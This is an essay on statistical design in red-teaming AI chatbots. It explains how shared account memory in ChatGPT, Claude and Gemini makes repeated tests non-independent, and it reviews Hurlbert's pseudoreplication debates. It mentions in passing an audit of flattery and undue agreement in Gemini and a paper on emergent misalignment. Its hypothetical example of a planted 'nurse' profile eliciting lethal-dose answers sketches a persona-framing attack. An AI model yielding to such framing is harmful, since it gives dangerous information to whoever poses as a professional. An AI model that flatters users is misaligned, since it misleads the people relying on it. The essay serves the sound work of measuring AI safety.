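# Pseudoreplication in red-teaming when many tests share one account or memory state

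## What tests in one account have in common

Pseudoreplication is the statistical mistake of treating measurements as independent replicates of a condition when they are not. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named it in 1984, and ecologists have argued about it ever since. The same question now comes up in red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out where it behaves unsafely. Red-teamers give a chatbot prompts or scripted conversations and report the failure rate, the share of tests in which the model did something they count as unsafe. Often one person runs all of these tests from a single account. That account may hold information from earlier conversations, and the chatbot may use it in later ones. A hundred tests could then provide much less information than a hundred independent observations.

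Suppose a baker wants to know whether rolls brown better at 220 degrees than at 200. She bakes twelve rolls in one oven at 200 and twelve in another at 220, then measures the colour of each roll. She can set the temperature of an oven but not of a single roll inside it, so the oven is her experimental unit, the smallest thing that can receive a different condition independently of the others. A replicate is a separate experimental unit under the same condition. The baker therefore has twelve measurements at each temperature but only one replicate. If the hotter oven also has a broken fan, all twelve of its rolls will be affected, and she can't tell whether the fan or the temperature caused the difference. She needs more ovens at each temperature, because more rolls from the same two ovens would not separate the two effects.

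The dispute in red-teaming is about whether an account is like the oven, and its tests like the rolls.

### A plain API call and a logged-in product

One way to test a model is through its API (application programming interface), which lets the tester's own program send text to the model and get text back. Tests run through plain API calls are stateless, meaning the model receives nothing from earlier tests unless the program includes it. The model's parameters don't change between calls either, so test 50 runs on the same model as test 1 unless the provider updates it in between.

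The other route is the chatbot product that ordinary users log in to. There the provider's software combines the tester's prompt with the provider's standing instructions, and it can add directions that the user has written, stored notes about the user and passages from old chats. "Memory" in these products is text that the software has saved and can include, in full or as a summary, in the model's later inputs. The model does not learn this text the way it learns in training.

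A session is one conversation, from opening a new chat to leaving it. Opening a new chat clears the visible conversation, but with memory on, the new session starts from a memory state. This is the stored information about the user that the system can give the model when the test begins. If an earlier test changed that state and the change affects a later test's result, the later test shows carry-over.

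### How memory works in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT has had two memory systems, and some accounts can still switch between them. The older system keeps a list of short notes called saved memories, such as "I'm traveling to Singapore in July". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the newer system, ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and only on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds a memory state from many past chats without the user asking. The June 2026 version bases all of memory on this process.

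The change affects when a test alters the account's memory. ChatGPT writes a saved memory during a session, and it exists from then on. Dreaming runs in the background, so the tester doesn't see when it processes a given test, and its output may combine several tests.

According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions that the user writes), files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. It looks for context where that is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching all of this for every response. Two tests that begin from the same memory state may therefore receive different parts of it, or none. The tester can't fully check what each test received. OpenAI warns that the memory summary in the settings leaves things out, and that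 the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves separate topics to memory during a chat, sometimes because the user asks and sometimes unprompted. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions that a deadline has moved, and the new date is available in the next conversation. A small number of organisations still have the earlier version, which updates a summary of past chats every 24 hours. Tests from one afternoon might all start from the same summary under the earlier version, while each could start from a slightly different memory state under the current one.

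Claude also has a search function that is separate from memory. On paid plans it can search past chats and bring passages into the current one, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, a request from the model to other software. Turning memory off is therefore not enough to isolate a test. If a tester switches it off for one chat before sending the first message, that chat neither uses memory nor adds to it, but it stays in the account's history, where Anthropic notes that a search from another conversation can still find it. Only an incognito chat stays out of both memory and the account's history.

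Google's Gemini draws on the widest range of material. Users can enter facts and preferences for it to keep, and it also uses past chats. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that the past-chats feature was reaching free accounts everywhere except Europe. A feature called Personal Intelligence also lets Gemini read connected Google services such as Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini determines for each prompt whether custom instructions, past chats or app data could help with the answer.

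Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that Gemini 3, the model at the time, could take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, but one user's emails and photos often exceed that many times over. The model therefore calls a retrieval engine, and the system selects and condenses what seems relevant and places it in the model's working memory, a step Google calls context packing. Venkatachary lists "tunnel vision" among the known faults of this selection. For example, a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. An account with a hundred chats about explosives or malware might be prone to the same fault, though Venkatachary's examples all come from everyday use.

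Turning off personalization in Gemini, much as in Claude, does not fully isolate a chat. Personalization is on by default in each new chat, and Google says that a chat with it turned off can still affect answers in other chats. Deleting information can also leave traces. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) had Gemini store the fact that its user owned two cats, then told it to remove that fact. Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it still had a record of a change concerning cats. This is one journalist's trial with one fact, but it shows that an account after a deletion need not match an account that never held the information.

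Providers try to keep some of the content of red-team prompts out of memory. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* rules out storing anything that violates the company's usage policy. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Gemini won't save information when Google's systems detect a possible violation of its terms. The text of an attack may therefore never become a stored memory, but the harmless material around it can. Claude's memory is meant to hold a user's role, projects and professional context, which would include a tester's opening line such as "I'm a nurse on a night shift." Both rules also cover only what the system saves as memory, so it may still be able to draw on the old chat itself.

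### How much the system stores unasked

Testers may not be able to avoid all this by never asking the chatbot to remember anything. The best evidence comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the real ChatGPT histories of 80 people. The participants came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, and each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. They requested copies of their data under European privacy law and donated them to the researchers.

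ChatGPT saved memories with an internal tool that left a trace in the exported files each time. Dash and colleagues searched for these traces and matched each one to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 participants. The memories came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, so about one message in eleven led to a memory. The rate over all conversations must be lower, because this figure leaves out conversations in which ChatGPT stored nothing.

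To find out who had started each update, the researchers searched the user messages for words such as "remember", "store", "save" and "forget". Only 84 of the 2,050 memories, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request. The search found no request behind the other 96%. It would miss a user who writes "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", but it would have to miss an enormous number of requests to change the finding that most memories were saved without one. OpenAI later described saved memories as dependent on strong cues, which fits poorly with this result, because if cues were needed, most of them were not instructions.

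Two limits matter more for red-teaming. The participants were regular users using the system for their own purposes, and nobody knows whether a run of adversarial prompts produces memories at a similar rate. The data also cover the older saved-memory system. Dreaming needs no request, so the share of memories that users ask for is unlikely to have risen since.

Using a language model, the researchers classified 52% of the memories as containing psychological information, such as a user's goals, beliefs or fears. One example was a note about a fear of failure in career decisions. Such a note describes the person writing the prompts, and it can appear in the context for a test on an unrelated subject.

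### Carry-over and common background

Tests in one account can share four things, but only memory can carry the effect of one test into the next. Stored memories and referenced chats both count as memory here, whatever the settings menu calls them, because a later test may receive material from an earlier one through either. OpenAI also reserves a limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when the user has turned memory off. Red-team prompts could plausibly trigger this use, and anything from an earlier test that reached a later one this way would also be carry-over.

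The account's profile and custom instructions work differently, because they are in place before the first test and stay the same for every test until someone edits them. If the tester once told the chatbot to be brief and skip warnings, that instruction affects test 1 as much as test 200. The same is true of the account name, which ChatGPT may use, and of the emails in a connected inbox.

Tests in one account also share account-level settings that the tester may not see. The plan is the most obvious. An update to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) explains that when OpenAI extended its improved memory to free accounts in June 2025, they got a lightweight version with short-term continuity, while paying users got a longer-term one. Defaults can also depend on when an organisation was created. In most organisations created on or after October 31, 2026, Claude's memory starts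 on for each member, and in older ones it is off until the member turns it on.

Even the published rules don't reliably show which features a particular account has. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found Gemini's new memory page working on a free account outside the United States, although Google had said it was limited to American users with a paid plan. The page was missing from the mobile app. Those differences were visible on the screen, but differences caused by routing or A/B assignment may not be. In routing, the provider's software chooses which model or configuration handles a request. In A/B assignment, the provider gives accounts different versions of a feature to compare them. OpenAI introduced memory in a somewhat similar way in February 2024, when it switched the feature on for a small portion of users to learn how useful it was. Accounts inside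 and outside that group were different products to test, for reasons unrelated to the tester's prompts.

Finally, the tests share a tester and a period as common background. One person has one way of phrasing an attack and one threshold for calling an answer unsafe, and tests from the same week probably run on the same version of the model. A tester who finds a weakness on Monday will write sharper prompts on Tuesday, which changes the prompts the model receives but not how it responds to a given prompt. Fixing the list of prompts beforehand removes this problem.

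Changing the order of the tests or wiping the memory shows the practical difference between common background and carry-over. Common background affects every test regardless of order and remains after a complete memory reset. Carry-over depends on the earlier tests, can build up as testing continues, and disappears if nothing from one test can reach another.

### A constructed case

In a hypothetical example, one tester runs six studies of 40 tests each on one account with memory on, starting a new session for every test. Of the 240 tests, 60 (25%) fail.

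If the 240 tests were independent, the standard error of the 25% rate would be the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / 240, or about 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 19.5% to 30.5%. The six studies might also reassure a reader because they look like an original finding and five replications.

The first test of the second study starts with whatever the previous 40 tests left in memory, and the last study starts with what the previous 200 left. All 240 tests also share custom instructions, a plan, unseen assignments and one tester's judgement. The standard error formula does not adjust for any of this.

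## The strict view that one account is one replicate

On the strictest view, the tester with 240 tests has a sample of one account. The 25% failure rate may describe that account accurately, but neither these tests nor another 240 in the same account would show how far another account would differ from it.

The case for this view comes from Hurlbert's *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984), which coined the term "pseudoreplication". Hurlbert applies the term only when a researcher uses inferential statistics to test for the effect of a treatment, a condition the experimenter imposes. Inferential statistics, such as significance tests and confidence intervals, generalize from a sample to a larger population.

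One of his examples is about leaves rotting on a lake bed. A researcher wants to know whether maple leaves decompose faster at a depth of one metre than at ten, and puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. If the two sets of bags differ significantly (by more than chance would usually produce), that is evidence that the two spots differ, but not that the two depths differ across the lake bed, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. A red-teamer who runs 240 tests in one account and reports a failure rate for the chatbot is similarly drawing a conclusion about all accounts from tests of only one.

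Hurlbert reviewed 156 ecology papers reporting 176 field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 48 of the experiments, which was 27% of the total and 48% of the 101 that used inferential statistics. Among those 101, the share ranged from 26% in studies of freshwater plankton to 62% in studies of life on the seabed. In *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, Hurlbert (1993) recalled that one reviewer saw nothing new in the manuscript of this review and wanted it cut to a letter. The American Statistical Association later gave the paper a prize for the best paper in biometry of 1984.

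Hurlbert's 48% may be somewhat too high. Heffner, Butler and Reilly (1996), in *Pseudoreplication Revisited*, repeated his survey on newer papers and at first found pseudoreplication in 29% of them. The figure fell to 12% (14 of 119) after they wrote to the papers' authors and learned that they had misunderstood some of the designs, often because the papers described them badly. Hurlbert also worked from published papers, so he may have misjudged some too.

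### Why Hurlbert asks for replication and interspersion

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the pesticide DDT affects plankton. She lines up eight aquaria on a bench, adds DDT to the four on the left and keeps the other four as controls. Someone then leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde at the control end for an afternoon. Unaware of the bottle, she concludes that DDT stimulates photosynthesis.

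Hurlbert uses this story to argue for interspersion, the mixing of treated and untreated units in space and time. If the researcher had alternated the treated and untreated aquaria, the fumes would have reached both groups about equally. This would have added noise to the results but would have been unlikely to create a false effect of DDT.

Replication shows how much units under the same treatment vary for reasons unrelated to the treatment. The researcher needs this information to judge whether a difference between treatments is larger than chance would produce. With only one unit per treatment, she cannot estimate this variation, however many times she measures that unit.

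For red-teamers, interspersion mainly means mixing the groups over time. If a team tests all its memory-on accounts in March and all its memory-off accounts in April, a model update at the end of March could create a false difference between the groups, as the formaldehyde did. Alternating the two groups within each week would spread the update's effect over both.

Separate units may still depend on each other. Hurlbert rejects a layout in which all the treated aquaria share one heating or filtration system and all the controls share another, because a single motor failure would affect one whole group. Four memory-on accounts connected to one Gmail inbox would have the same flaw if the memory-off accounts used a different inbox. He accepts two fixes, and the equivalents here would be to give each account its own inbox or to connect all accounts in both conditions to the same one.

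### Simple pseudoreplication: one account per condition

Hurlbert calls the error simple pseudoreplication when each treatment has only one unit and the researcher counts samples from that unit as replicates. In his example, a herbicide has no effect on beetles. A researcher divides a field into two halves that look the same but have 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. She sprays one half and compares samples from both.

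With three samples from each half, a t test set to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 6% of the time. The rate rises to 9% with ten samples and 16% with thirty, and it approaches 100% as the number grows. The test correctly detects that the two halves differ, but the researcher wrongly attributes the difference to the herbicide. If she instead randomly assigned many small plots across the field to be sprayed or left unsprayed, the false-alarm rate would stay at 5% for any number of plots.

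The counterpart in red-teaming is to run tests with memory on in one account and memory off in another. The difference in failure rates then has three parts:

observed difference = effect of memory + difference between the two accounts + sampling noise

Running more tests reduces only the noise. The other two parts always appear as a sum, so the tester can't separate them, just as the baker couldn't separate the effect of the temperature from that of the broken fan.

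Suppose memory has no effect, but the two accounts have true failure rates of 28% and 22% for some unrelated reason, and the tests within each account are otherwise independent. The chance that a standard significance test wrongly reports an effect of memory rises with the number of tests per account, from about 9% with 40 tests to 28% with 200 and 87% with 1,000.

Hurlbert rejects ecologists' practice of comparing two plots or ponds before an experiment and going ahead if they don't differ significantly. Two field plots always differ in something, so a test that finds no difference only shows that the researcher took too few samples. The same objection would apply to comparing the two accounts before the experiment with memory off in both.

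A red-teamer may answer that accounts, unlike ponds, all run on the same model. This is the best reply to the strict view, and Hurlbert allows for it. He writes that an unreplicated comparison is valid if the units are identical when the treatment begins and stay identical afterwards, apart from the effect of the treatment. He thought this could never hold in ecology. Two new accounts on the same plan might come close to being identical on the first day, although unseen assignments could already make them differ. Once each account has stored its own memories, it is also doubtful that they stay identical apart from the treatment's effect. How much accounts differ has to be measured, and a tester with one account per condition has not measured it.

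The strict remedy is to use several accounts in each condition and compare their failure rates. A permutation test checks how unusual the observed split is among all possible splits of the accounts. With three accounts per condition, it can't reach the usual 5% threshold, because there are only 20 ways to divide six accounts into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four per condition, there are 70 ways, and the smallest p-value is about 0.03. Hurlbert gives the same minimum of four for the rank test he often recommends. Setting up eight accounts is tedious, but it takes much less work than using eight lakes in a field experiment.

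Ronald Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design, made the same mistake in 1923. He analysed a potato trial in which one half of the field had received manure and the other half none, and tested for an effect of manure as if the plots within each half were replicates. According to Hurlbert, he soon recognised his error.

### Temporal pseudoreplication: before and after a profile

In temporal pseudoreplication, the researcher samples the same unit on several dates and counts each date as a replicate of the treatment. Hurlbert's examples include a 1977 study of how copper affects algae, part of a programme that enclosed columns of seawater in large plastic bags. Successive samples from one bag resemble each other because they come from the same enclosed water, so sampling it on ten dates doesn't provide ten separate trials of copper.

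A red-teamer does the equivalent by running 20 sessions in an account, adding a profile that identifies the user as a nurse, running 20 more, and treating the result as 20 replicates against 20. The tester has added the profile only once, to one account. Using the same account in both periods removes any fixed difference between accounts, which is an advantage over the memory-on and memory-off comparison. But other things may have changed along with the profile. The provider may have updated the model that week, and the first 20 sessions may have left memories that affect the next 20.

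A second account that never gets the profile, tested on the same dates, would reveal an update that reached both accounts, but not a feature that the provider switched on in only one of them or a memory that only one had formed. Ecologists had proposed the same design to find out whether a factory's waste harms a river. They would sample upstream and downstream of the discharge, before and after it began, and test whether the gap between the two sites had changed. Hurlbert rejected the test because the gap between two stretches of river keeps changing even without any waste.

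Hurlbert accepts repeated measurements of the same unit. Twenty sessions give a better estimate of an account's failure rate than two. He objects only when the researcher counts the repeated measurements as independent replicates of the treatment.

### Sacrificial pseudoreplication: pooling several accounts

A team can use several accounts per condition and still analyze the results incorrectly. Hurlbert invented an example about whether foxes change the sex ratio of voles. The researcher fences foxes out of two plots, leaves two open, and traps voles a month later. Males make up 22 of 35 and 9 of 16 voles in one pair of plots, and 15 of 25 and 97 of 227 in the other.

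Pooling the voles from each pair of plots gives 61% males against 44%. The difference is significant in a chi-square test, which treats every vole as an independent observation. But 227 of the 303 voles come from one plot, and its low share of males produces the whole result. If each plot counts equally, the averages are 59.5% and 51.5%. A t test on the four plot percentages gives a p-value of about 0.48, which is no evidence of an effect. Hurlbert calls this error sacrificial because the researcher had real replicates but discarded the information about how much they varied.

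A red team makes the same mistake if it runs two accounts with memory on and two with memory off, then pools all the tests in each condition. If one account supplied three quarters of the tests, the result would largely reflect that account, including anything unusual about it. Hurlbert's remedy is to reduce each unit to one number, here the failure rate of each account, and compare those. He thinks more elaborate analyses of the individual measurements add no power to detect a treatment effect and leave more room for mistakes. This comparison won't mislead anyone, but with two accounts per condition it will rarely detect a difference.

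Some ecologists in Hurlbert's survey first tested whether the replicates differed significantly, and pooled them if they did not. He rejects this for the same reason he rejects the check before the experiment. Four accounts that "did not differ significantly" may have had too few tests each to reveal a difference.

Hurlbert also describes an implicit form of pseudoreplication, in which the researcher runs no significance test but reports averages with confidence intervals and discusses the difference between them as an effect. A chart with bars for "memory on" and "memory off", each from one account and with error bars that don't overlap, would fit this description. He makes an exception for authors who plainly warn that their data can't show whether the treatment had an effect.

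### The idea in language-model research

Language model researchers have begun to use Hurlbert's term "pseudoreplication", mostly for prompts, tasks and sessions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a framework first released in 2025, lists non-independence as a threat to psychological studies of language models. Its example is a study that draws 1,000 answers from one model and analyses them as if they came from 1,000 participants.

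In a companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) compares a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a person who reads 40 sentences. Both produce 40 observations from one source, and analysing them as independent participants is pseudoreplication. For studies that repeat a test many times, Lin takes the session as the experimental unit because its responses share a conversational history. With memory on, sessions in one account can also share a history, so the same reasoning would make the account the unit. Lin also advises researchers who use a web interface to record whether memory, custom instructions or conversation history were active.

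*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, treats the user as the unit in systems that involve real people, even when each user contributes many events. The events in an account share a source in much the same way, although an account is not quite a user, since one red-teamer can open several. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues more generally that independence is an assumption that needs justification, and that running more tests does not make the results independent.

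Several other papers from 2026 state what they count as one independent observation:

- Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, warns that four models run on three tasks do not make a sample of 12, because the four runs of a task share its structure. Corll counts tasks, and wants papers on agent benchmarks to name their unit as a matter of routine.
- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. In one measurement this turns 195 rows of data into 75 units.
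- Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, cite Hurlbert's sacrificial type and analyse their results by scenario.

The practice is far from universal. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, acknowledges that its significance tests treated 8,830 responses as independent although they came from 350 prompts.

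*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) bears on whether identical copies of a model stay identical. Each group in the experiment had eight copies of one model, which differed only in a short private brief. In some groups the copies discussed how to divide a budget over 30 rounds, while in others they received the same briefs but never talked. All the copies filled in a personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, at the start and at the end.

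The copies that had talked changed their answers more than the silent ones, by about 0.18 points per personality trait on a five-point scale. Because the copies in a group share a history, Zheng and colleagues count each group as one replicate. For each of two budget scenarios, they compared eight talking groups with five silent ones, which gave them 13 units instead of 104. The difference was still clear under this strict count, with p-values of 0.0008 and 0.0039.

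The experiment only partly models separate accounts, because accounts don't exchange messages. But Zheng and colleagues also ran groups in which each copy wrote and reflected alone for 30 rounds. These copies drifted further than the silent ones, by about three quarters as much as the copies that talked to each other did. A copy's own history was enough to change how it answered unrelated questions. This weakens the argument that testing one account is enough because all accounts run the same model, though the study measured questionnaire answers and not unsafe behaviour.

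The results can also make the strict view look excessive, because copies within a group resembled each other only weakly in how far they had drifted, and in some conditions not at all. A strict reader would still count groups rather than copies, because the researchers assigned the condition to the group and because copies that talk can influence each other.

### What a strict reader accepts from one account

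Hurlbert locates the error in the inference, not the data. He describes pseudoreplication as a combination of design and analysis that doesn't suit the hypothesis, so the same results can be sound evidence for one claim and pseudoreplicated for another. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a machine-learning paper, demonstrates this. Counting 90 pairs of results as independent overstates the sample about tenfold and makes a set of differences significant. With a proper count of independent observations, the same differences in the same data are not significant.

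He also defends experiments with one unit per treatment, because whole lakes are hard to replicate and a very large effect may not need replication. He praises the deforestation experiment at Hubbard Brook in New Hampshire and the fertilisation of whole lakes in Canada for showing convincing effects without replicates and with almost no inferential statistics. He would judge such results by common sense and knowledge of the system, without p-values. The ecologist Lauri Oksanen, and later Jeffrey Schank and Thomas Koehnle, disputed this restriction, and Hurlbert defended it in replies.

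By these standards, a single account can support several kinds of claim. If the chatbot gives one account working instructions for a nerve agent, that shows without any statistics that the product can fail in that way. "60 of 240 tests failed in this account" is a sound description. If failures jump from 2 in 100 to 90 in 100 on the day the tester adds a profile, a reader may reasonably suspect the profile, provided the tester reports what else changed and leaves out the p-value. A significance test comparing two accounts is also legitimate if the only conclusion drawn is that those two accounts differ.

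One account can even support a proper experiment if the tester can assign the condition test by test. In another of Hurlbert's examples, the researcher validly compares oak and maple leaves at one place by scattering bags of each at random within a small plot. Similarly, a red-teamer could assign two phrasings of an attack at random to 240 sessions in one account. The session would be the experimental unit, and the conclusion about the phrasings would hold for that account.

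Sessions in one account can count as separate replicates only if they don't affect each other. Heffner and colleagues give the example of 20 female rodents in separate cages, half of them on food with a plant compound that may trigger breeding. Each animal gets its own treatment, but a female in heat gives off airborne signals that can bring on heat in others, so 20 cages in one room don't provide ten independent replicates per condition. Carry-over between sessions would also make them dependent in an account with memory on. The tester would have to rule it out before counting 240 sessions as 240 replicates, even for a claim about that one account.

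## The view that it depends on what is claimed

Hurlbert's critics mostly accept his arithmetic, but they disagree with him about how much a single experiment can teach and whether measurements from one unit are as dependent as he suggested. Heffner and colleagues, who are among his allies, write that what counts as a replicate may depend on the hypothesis and on how far the researcher wants to generalize. In their example, a researcher removes sea urchins from boulders at several sites to see whether algae grow back. She may want to know how the sites differ, or only whether removal matters in general, and her analysis would treat the sites differently in each case.

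### Oksanen's defence of the single experiment

Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of experiments in ecology*, argued that pseudoreplication is largely a "pseudoissue". He reasoned that a prediction about all rocky shores in New England must hold for any one of them. A researcher can therefore test the prediction on two stretches of shore, assigning one at random to the treatment and keeping the other as a control.

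The prediction must exist before the experiment, leave little room to explain away a failure, and describe something that would be very unlikely to happen otherwise. Oksanen's model examples are the classic seashore experiments in which ecologists removed a dominant predator or competitor and the rest of the community changed far more than it normally does. He grants that replication is necessary when the systems vary enough on their own to hide the predicted contrast, and that Hurlbert is right about induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to a general rule.

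"Memory makes the chatbot somewhat less safe" would not meet these conditions. A better prediction is "in any account whose memory describes the user as a nurse, the chatbot will state the lethal dose of a common drug in at least 80% of tests, and in any account without that note, it will do so in fewer than 5%." If a tester tries this in one nurse account and gets the dose in 2 of 40 tests, that account is enough to show that the general prediction is false. If she gets it in 38 of 40, against 1 of 40 in an account without the note, the prediction has passed a test it could easily have failed.

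Oksanen also thinks ecologists give up too much to get replicates. Jars of microbes are easy to replicate and whole lakes are not, so a researcher who insists on replicates may end up studying jars when the question was about lakes. Red-teamers face a similar choice. A team can open twenty accounts in an afternoon, but they will all be empty. An account that someone has used every day for a year is hard to copy, but it is more relevant to questions about long-term users.

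His third argument is a formula. Let *pε* be the probability that sampling noise alone would produce the observed difference, and *pl* the probability that some local factor other than the treatment would. The probability of seeing the difference when the treatment has no effect is then

p₀ = 1 − (1 − pε)(1 − pl) = pε + pl − pε·pl

Researchers can calculate pε statistically, but they have to estimate pl from their knowledge of the system. Where experienced ecologists agree that pl is close to zero, p₀ is practically the same as the ordinary p-value. Oksanen compares leaving out the statistics because they cover only part of the question to refusing to take a trail because it ends short of the destination.

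Suppose a tester compares one account with memory on to one with memory off and finds a difference with pε = 0.01. If there is a 30% chance that the two accounts would differ this much anyway, p₀ is about 0.31. A thousand more tests could reduce pε almost to zero, but p₀ would still be 0.30. If the chance of such a difference between accounts is only 0.1%, p₀ is about 0.011, and one account per condition is nearly enough.

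The conclusion then depends entirely on pl, which is a matter of opinion. Oksanen rejects Bayesian statistics for published work because researchers would have to get their priors by interviewing colleagues, which he thinks invites manipulation. His pl has the same weakness. Ecologists can at least draw on decades of observing shores and lakes, whereas few red-teamers have compared enough accounts to say how much they normally differ.

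### Hurlbert's reply, and Oksanen's answer to it

Hurlbert replied in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* (2004) that Oksanen had misidentified the error, which lies in the analysis and not in running an experiment with one unit per treatment. Hurlbert also saw no reason for the choice of test to depend on whether the researcher was reasoning from a theory or towards one.

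His most damaging point concerns predictions that give only a direction. As in his beetle example, enough measurements in two units will almost certainly produce a significant difference even if the treatment does nothing, and random assignment gives that difference a 50% chance of going the predicted way. If a red-teamer predicts that memory raises the failure rate and runs thousands of tests in one account per condition, the results would seem to confirm the prediction about half the time even if memory had no effect. A proper test at the 5% level would do so 2.5% of the time.

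Oksanen and Hurlbert also disagreed about how to spend a fixed budget. Oksanen preferred many unreplicated experiments in different places, which someone could later combine in a meta-analysis. In red-teaming, the equivalent would be ten teams with one account each instead of one team with ten accounts. Hurlbert doubted that a meta-analysis could compensate for the noise in such studies. The ten teams would also probably use different prompts and different thresholds for "unsafe", and a reader couldn't separate those differences from differences between accounts.

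Hurlbert also corrected the abstract of his 1984 paper, which had implied that no test for a treatment effect is valid unless the treatments are replicated. He called this a simple error. One exception is a treatment applied in different amounts. For example, a team could set up seven accounts with 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 60 earlier attack sessions, one account at each level, and fit a straight line to their failure rates. The scatter around the line shows how much accounts vary, so the team can test whether the slope differs from zero. If the true relation is curved, the test becomes less sensitive but doesn't produce more false alarms.

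The other exception is an experiment that crosses two factors, such as memory on or off with five user profiles, and uses one account for each of the ten combinations. The team can then estimate the background variation from how much the effect of memory varies across the profiles. Both exceptions still require several accounts, but not several in exactly the same condition.

Oksanen, in *The devil lies in details*, answered that the 50% objection applies only to researchers who predict just the direction of an effect, whereas he had also predicted its size. He expected lake islands without predatory mammals to have far more voles than the mainland and to lose their woody plants, and he reports that both happened. He also pointed to the collapse of prickly pear cactus in Australia after the moth *Cactoblastis* was introduced. With no replicate or control, ecologists strictly know only that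 one event followed the other, yet he knew of nobody who objected to calling the collapse an effect of the moth.

He also conceded that the label "pseudoreplication" is deserved when authors present such a contrast as a statistically demonstrated effect of the treatment. He proposed the name "experimental events" for the other studies, in which authors state plainly that they have no statistical proof of a treatment effect, and readers judge whether anything else could plausibly explain a change of that size at that moment.

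Despite their tone, Hurlbert and Oksanen by this point agreed that one unit per treatment can be informative, especially when the effect is dramatic, and that a p-value from two units is not statistical proof that the treatment worked. They still disagreed about error bars. Oksanen regards them as a courtesy to readers, while Hurlbert had warned in 1984 that they make an unreplicated comparison look more convincing than it is. A red-teamer could probably satisfy both by printing an interval for each account, labelling it as applying to that account only, and stating that the comparison can't separate the effect of memory from other differences between the accounts.

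Two other ecologists, Cottenie and De Meester, proposed in 2003 that one sample is enough to confirm something about an individual system, but that a claim about a population needs replication. Oksanen quoted them in his reply but thought their proposal still gave induction too much credit. Induction is hard to avoid for failure rates, though, because nobody has a theory that predicts the rate for every account.

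### Are tests in one account dependent at all?

Schank and Koehnle reopened the dispute on different grounds in 2009 with *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*. They argued that the concept is based on a misunderstanding of statistical independence, that other fields handle similar problems with more advanced statistics, and that no universal criteria exist for accepting or rejecting an experiment.

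Koehnle and Schank give their clearest example in *An Ancient Black Art* (2009), their reply to commentators. They wrote that when several fish share a pond, measuring one provides no information about the body size of the others, so the measurements are independent.

This is right if the researcher already knows the average size of fish in that pond. If she doesn't, a large first fish is some evidence that the pond has plenty of food, so the next fish is more likely to be large too. The same holds for accounts. Suppose half of all accounts fail 40% of the time and the other half 10%. If there is no carry-over between tests, a tester who knows she has a 40% account learns nothing about test 2 from a failure in test 1. A tester who picks an account at random initially estimates a 25% chance of failure, and after one failure her estimate for the next test in that account rises to 34%.

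Hurlbert (2010), in *Pseudoreplication capstone*, draws a similar distinction for two plots, one sprayed with herbicide and one unsprayed. Random samples from them are independent for testing whether the plots differ, but not for testing whether the herbicide has an effect. He writes that independence can only be judged for a data set and a stated hypothesis together.

For a claim about one prompt, repeated answers to it are independent trials, because they are draws from one distribution and none affects the others. For a claim about prompts in general, a hundred such answers are still a sample of one prompt. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, writes that repeating a prompt doesn't give independent trials, because every answer comes from the same distribution. He is right if the claim is about prompts in general,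 but not if it is about that one prompt. He advises varying the personas and settings as widely as possible, and generalizing only to the same model with the same settings and similarly chosen prompts.

The commentators on Schank and Koehnle mostly sided with Hurlbert. Todd Freeberg and Jeffrey Lucas titled their piece "Pseudoreplication is (still) a problem", and by Hurlbert's account only Richard Coss broadly agreed with Schank and Koehnle. Hurlbert later listed twelve errors in Koehnle and Schank's reply and sent the list to everyone involved and to two professional statisticians. Freeberg, Lucas, a third commentator and both statisticians found no mistakes in his corrections. Coss declined to comment, and Koehnle and Schank answered that they saw no error on their part. Several of the twelve concern what Hurlbert had or hadn't written, so the dispute was partly about attribution.

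Coss (2009), in *Pseudoreplication conventions are testable hypotheses*, argued that Hurlbert's claims about when measurements lose their independence are hypotheses that researchers should test with data. Hurlbert found it "highly curious" that anyone would test for the existence of experimental units, because the researcher fixes them when she decides what to treat separately. These two positions are compatible. If a tester switches memory on for a whole account, the account is the unit for that treatment, whatever the data look like. But the tester still needs data to find out how much the accounts differ, and so how wrong a standard formula would be.

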